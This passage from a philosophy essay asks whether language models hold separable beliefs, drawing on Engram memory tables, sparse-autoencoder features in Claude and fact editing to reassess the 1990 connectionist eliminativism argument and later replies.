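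Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. The one with 5.7 billion of its parameters in Engram tables scored 60.4 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the other scored 57.4. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, they scored 55.9 and 50.9 respectively. Larger models now use Engram too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one with 196 billion Engram parameters, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies that model along with one from Qwen.

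Engram's tables are the closest thing in a language model to the registers that Gallistel thinks brains must have, but phrases share rows. If a model has 100,000 tokens and a table has 16 million rows, there are 10 billion possible pairs of tokens, or about 600 per row, although most pairs never occur in real text. To limit confusion, Engram uses eight tables for each length of phrase, each with a different hash, so two phrases that share a row in one table will almost never share rows in all eight. Erasing the eight rows for one pair of tokens would remove only an eighth of the entry for another pair that shared one of those rows. Similarly, in mice, any two memories may share few engram cells although each cell serves many memories.

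The tables also allow one item to be active while others stay idle. When the text is about a hotel, the model doesn't look up the rows for a train unless the phrases happen to share some. The rest of the model doesn't use all its weights at once either. Cheng and colleagues used a common design called *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many groups of weights. Their model used 3.8 billion of its 26.7 billion parameters for any one token. Network A, by contrast, used every weight leading from an active input, whatever the question was. However, each group of weights in the larger model probably helps to store a great many facts.

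Engram gives fairly separate storage to phrases, but not to beliefs. The entry for "Princess of Wales" might help the model retrieve dozens of facts about Diana, and erasing it could affect all of them. The same facts could also come up in a text that never uses the phrase. "Kangaroos are marsupials" and "a kangaroo is a kind of marsupial" would lead to different rows, although they express the same belief. A better test would be to change the rows for one name so that the model answered one question about that person differently, and then check its other answers about them.

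### A code in the activity

Ramsey and colleagues granted that finding a hidden, discrete code in a network would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers have found something like this in language models' activity. As Chalmers describes, they train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to represent the activity in one layer using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had 34 million units, with about 100 active at once. One unit stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified the matching activity in the model, it kept bringing up the bridge.

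This weakens one condition of the 1990 argument, that a network's hidden units don't stand for anything we could name. A single unit in Claude may have no clear meaning, but combinations of units can. The evidence is incomplete, since just under half of the 34 million combinations seemed to have a clear meaning, and Claude itself interpreted them. The combination for the bridge also responded to other bridges.

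Like concept cells in people, these units mostly represent things rather than claims about them. Chalmers also discusses work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues on how a model tracks which concepts belong together. When a model reads that Greg lives in Italy, the patterns for "Greg" and "Italy" seem to share values in one part of the model's activity. Such a code could distinguish a closed hotel and a running train from a closed train line and a working hotel lift.

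But this code is in the model's activity, so it concerns occurrent states. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) also study occurrent states in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, where they search models' activations for representations that resemble beliefs. A model could produce well-separated patterns of activity from weights that store everything together. The hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind would have to be in the weights, so the evidence from editing is more relevant to it.

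### The 1990 argument today

Few philosophers seem to have applied the 1990 argument to current AI in detail. According to Millière and Buckner, those who doubt that language models have beliefs often say that treating the models like people is a mistake, or that the models' answers are too unstable. Neither objection depends on how the models store facts.

Subotić (2021) does defend the argument in *Zdravorazumska psihologija, eliminativizam i sadašnjost konekcionizma*, a paper in Serbian on commonsense psychology and present-day connectionism. She considers *long short-term memory* networks, a kind of recurrent network. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, which Network A couldn't do. But that information is an occurrent state, and what the network learned in training is still in its weights. So recurrence by itself doesn't change how a network would store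 a standing belief.

Much of Subotić's defense is a reply to Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who argued in 1994 that commonsense psychology requires only that an occurrent belief can have an effect while merely dispositional ones do nothing. A network meets this requirement, they said, because its current pattern of activity drives what happens next, while its dispositions to produce other patterns stay idle. Subotić answers, following Ramsey, that all the stored information helps to produce the current pattern, so nobody can say which parts are idle. She thinks the size of newer networks makes this even clearer.

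The two-connection memory shows that this doesn't follow, because information can share every weight in use and still have no effect on the output. Size may also weaken her argument, since a larger layer has more room for facts that hardly overlap. ROME, introduced a year after her paper, changed one answer at a time in models with billions of weights.

Subotić also rejects Egan's claim that commonsense psychology implies nothing about how the mind is built. She compares beliefs to the heart, which works as it does whether or not ordinary people understand it. That is true, but if Egan is right, no discovery about how the mind is built can refute commonsense psychology. Subotić concludes that cognitive science can do without beliefs and desires, but that historians and anthropologists can go on using them as helpful ways to understand people.

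Chalmers comes closest to applying the parity reply to AI, since he thinks beliefs and desires can help explain AI systems as well as people, even if both are connectionist. He also suggests that researchers could avoid the dispute by looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that represent how things are or set goals but don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has such states. An eliminativist could accept this proposal because it doesn't imply that beliefs exist as commonsense psychology conceives them.

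*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) starts from a premise closer to the 1990 paper's. It argues that language models process continuous lists of numbers rather than discrete propositions, and contrasts this view with Chalmers's attempt to interpret the models in terms of propositions. But describing the numbers doesn't settle whether a model's facts can change separately, just as describing how the word processor's sentences are scattered doesn't settle whether they can.

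*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that having a belief doesn't require anything metaphysically demanding, such as consciousness. If so, people's habit of saying that language models believe things is some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that the models do. On this view, distributed storage wouldn't prevent a machine or a person from having beliefs. But Clouseau's case suggests that a system has beliefs only if one of them can affect a conclusion while another does not, and a conversation with a language model can't show whether the model meets that requirement.
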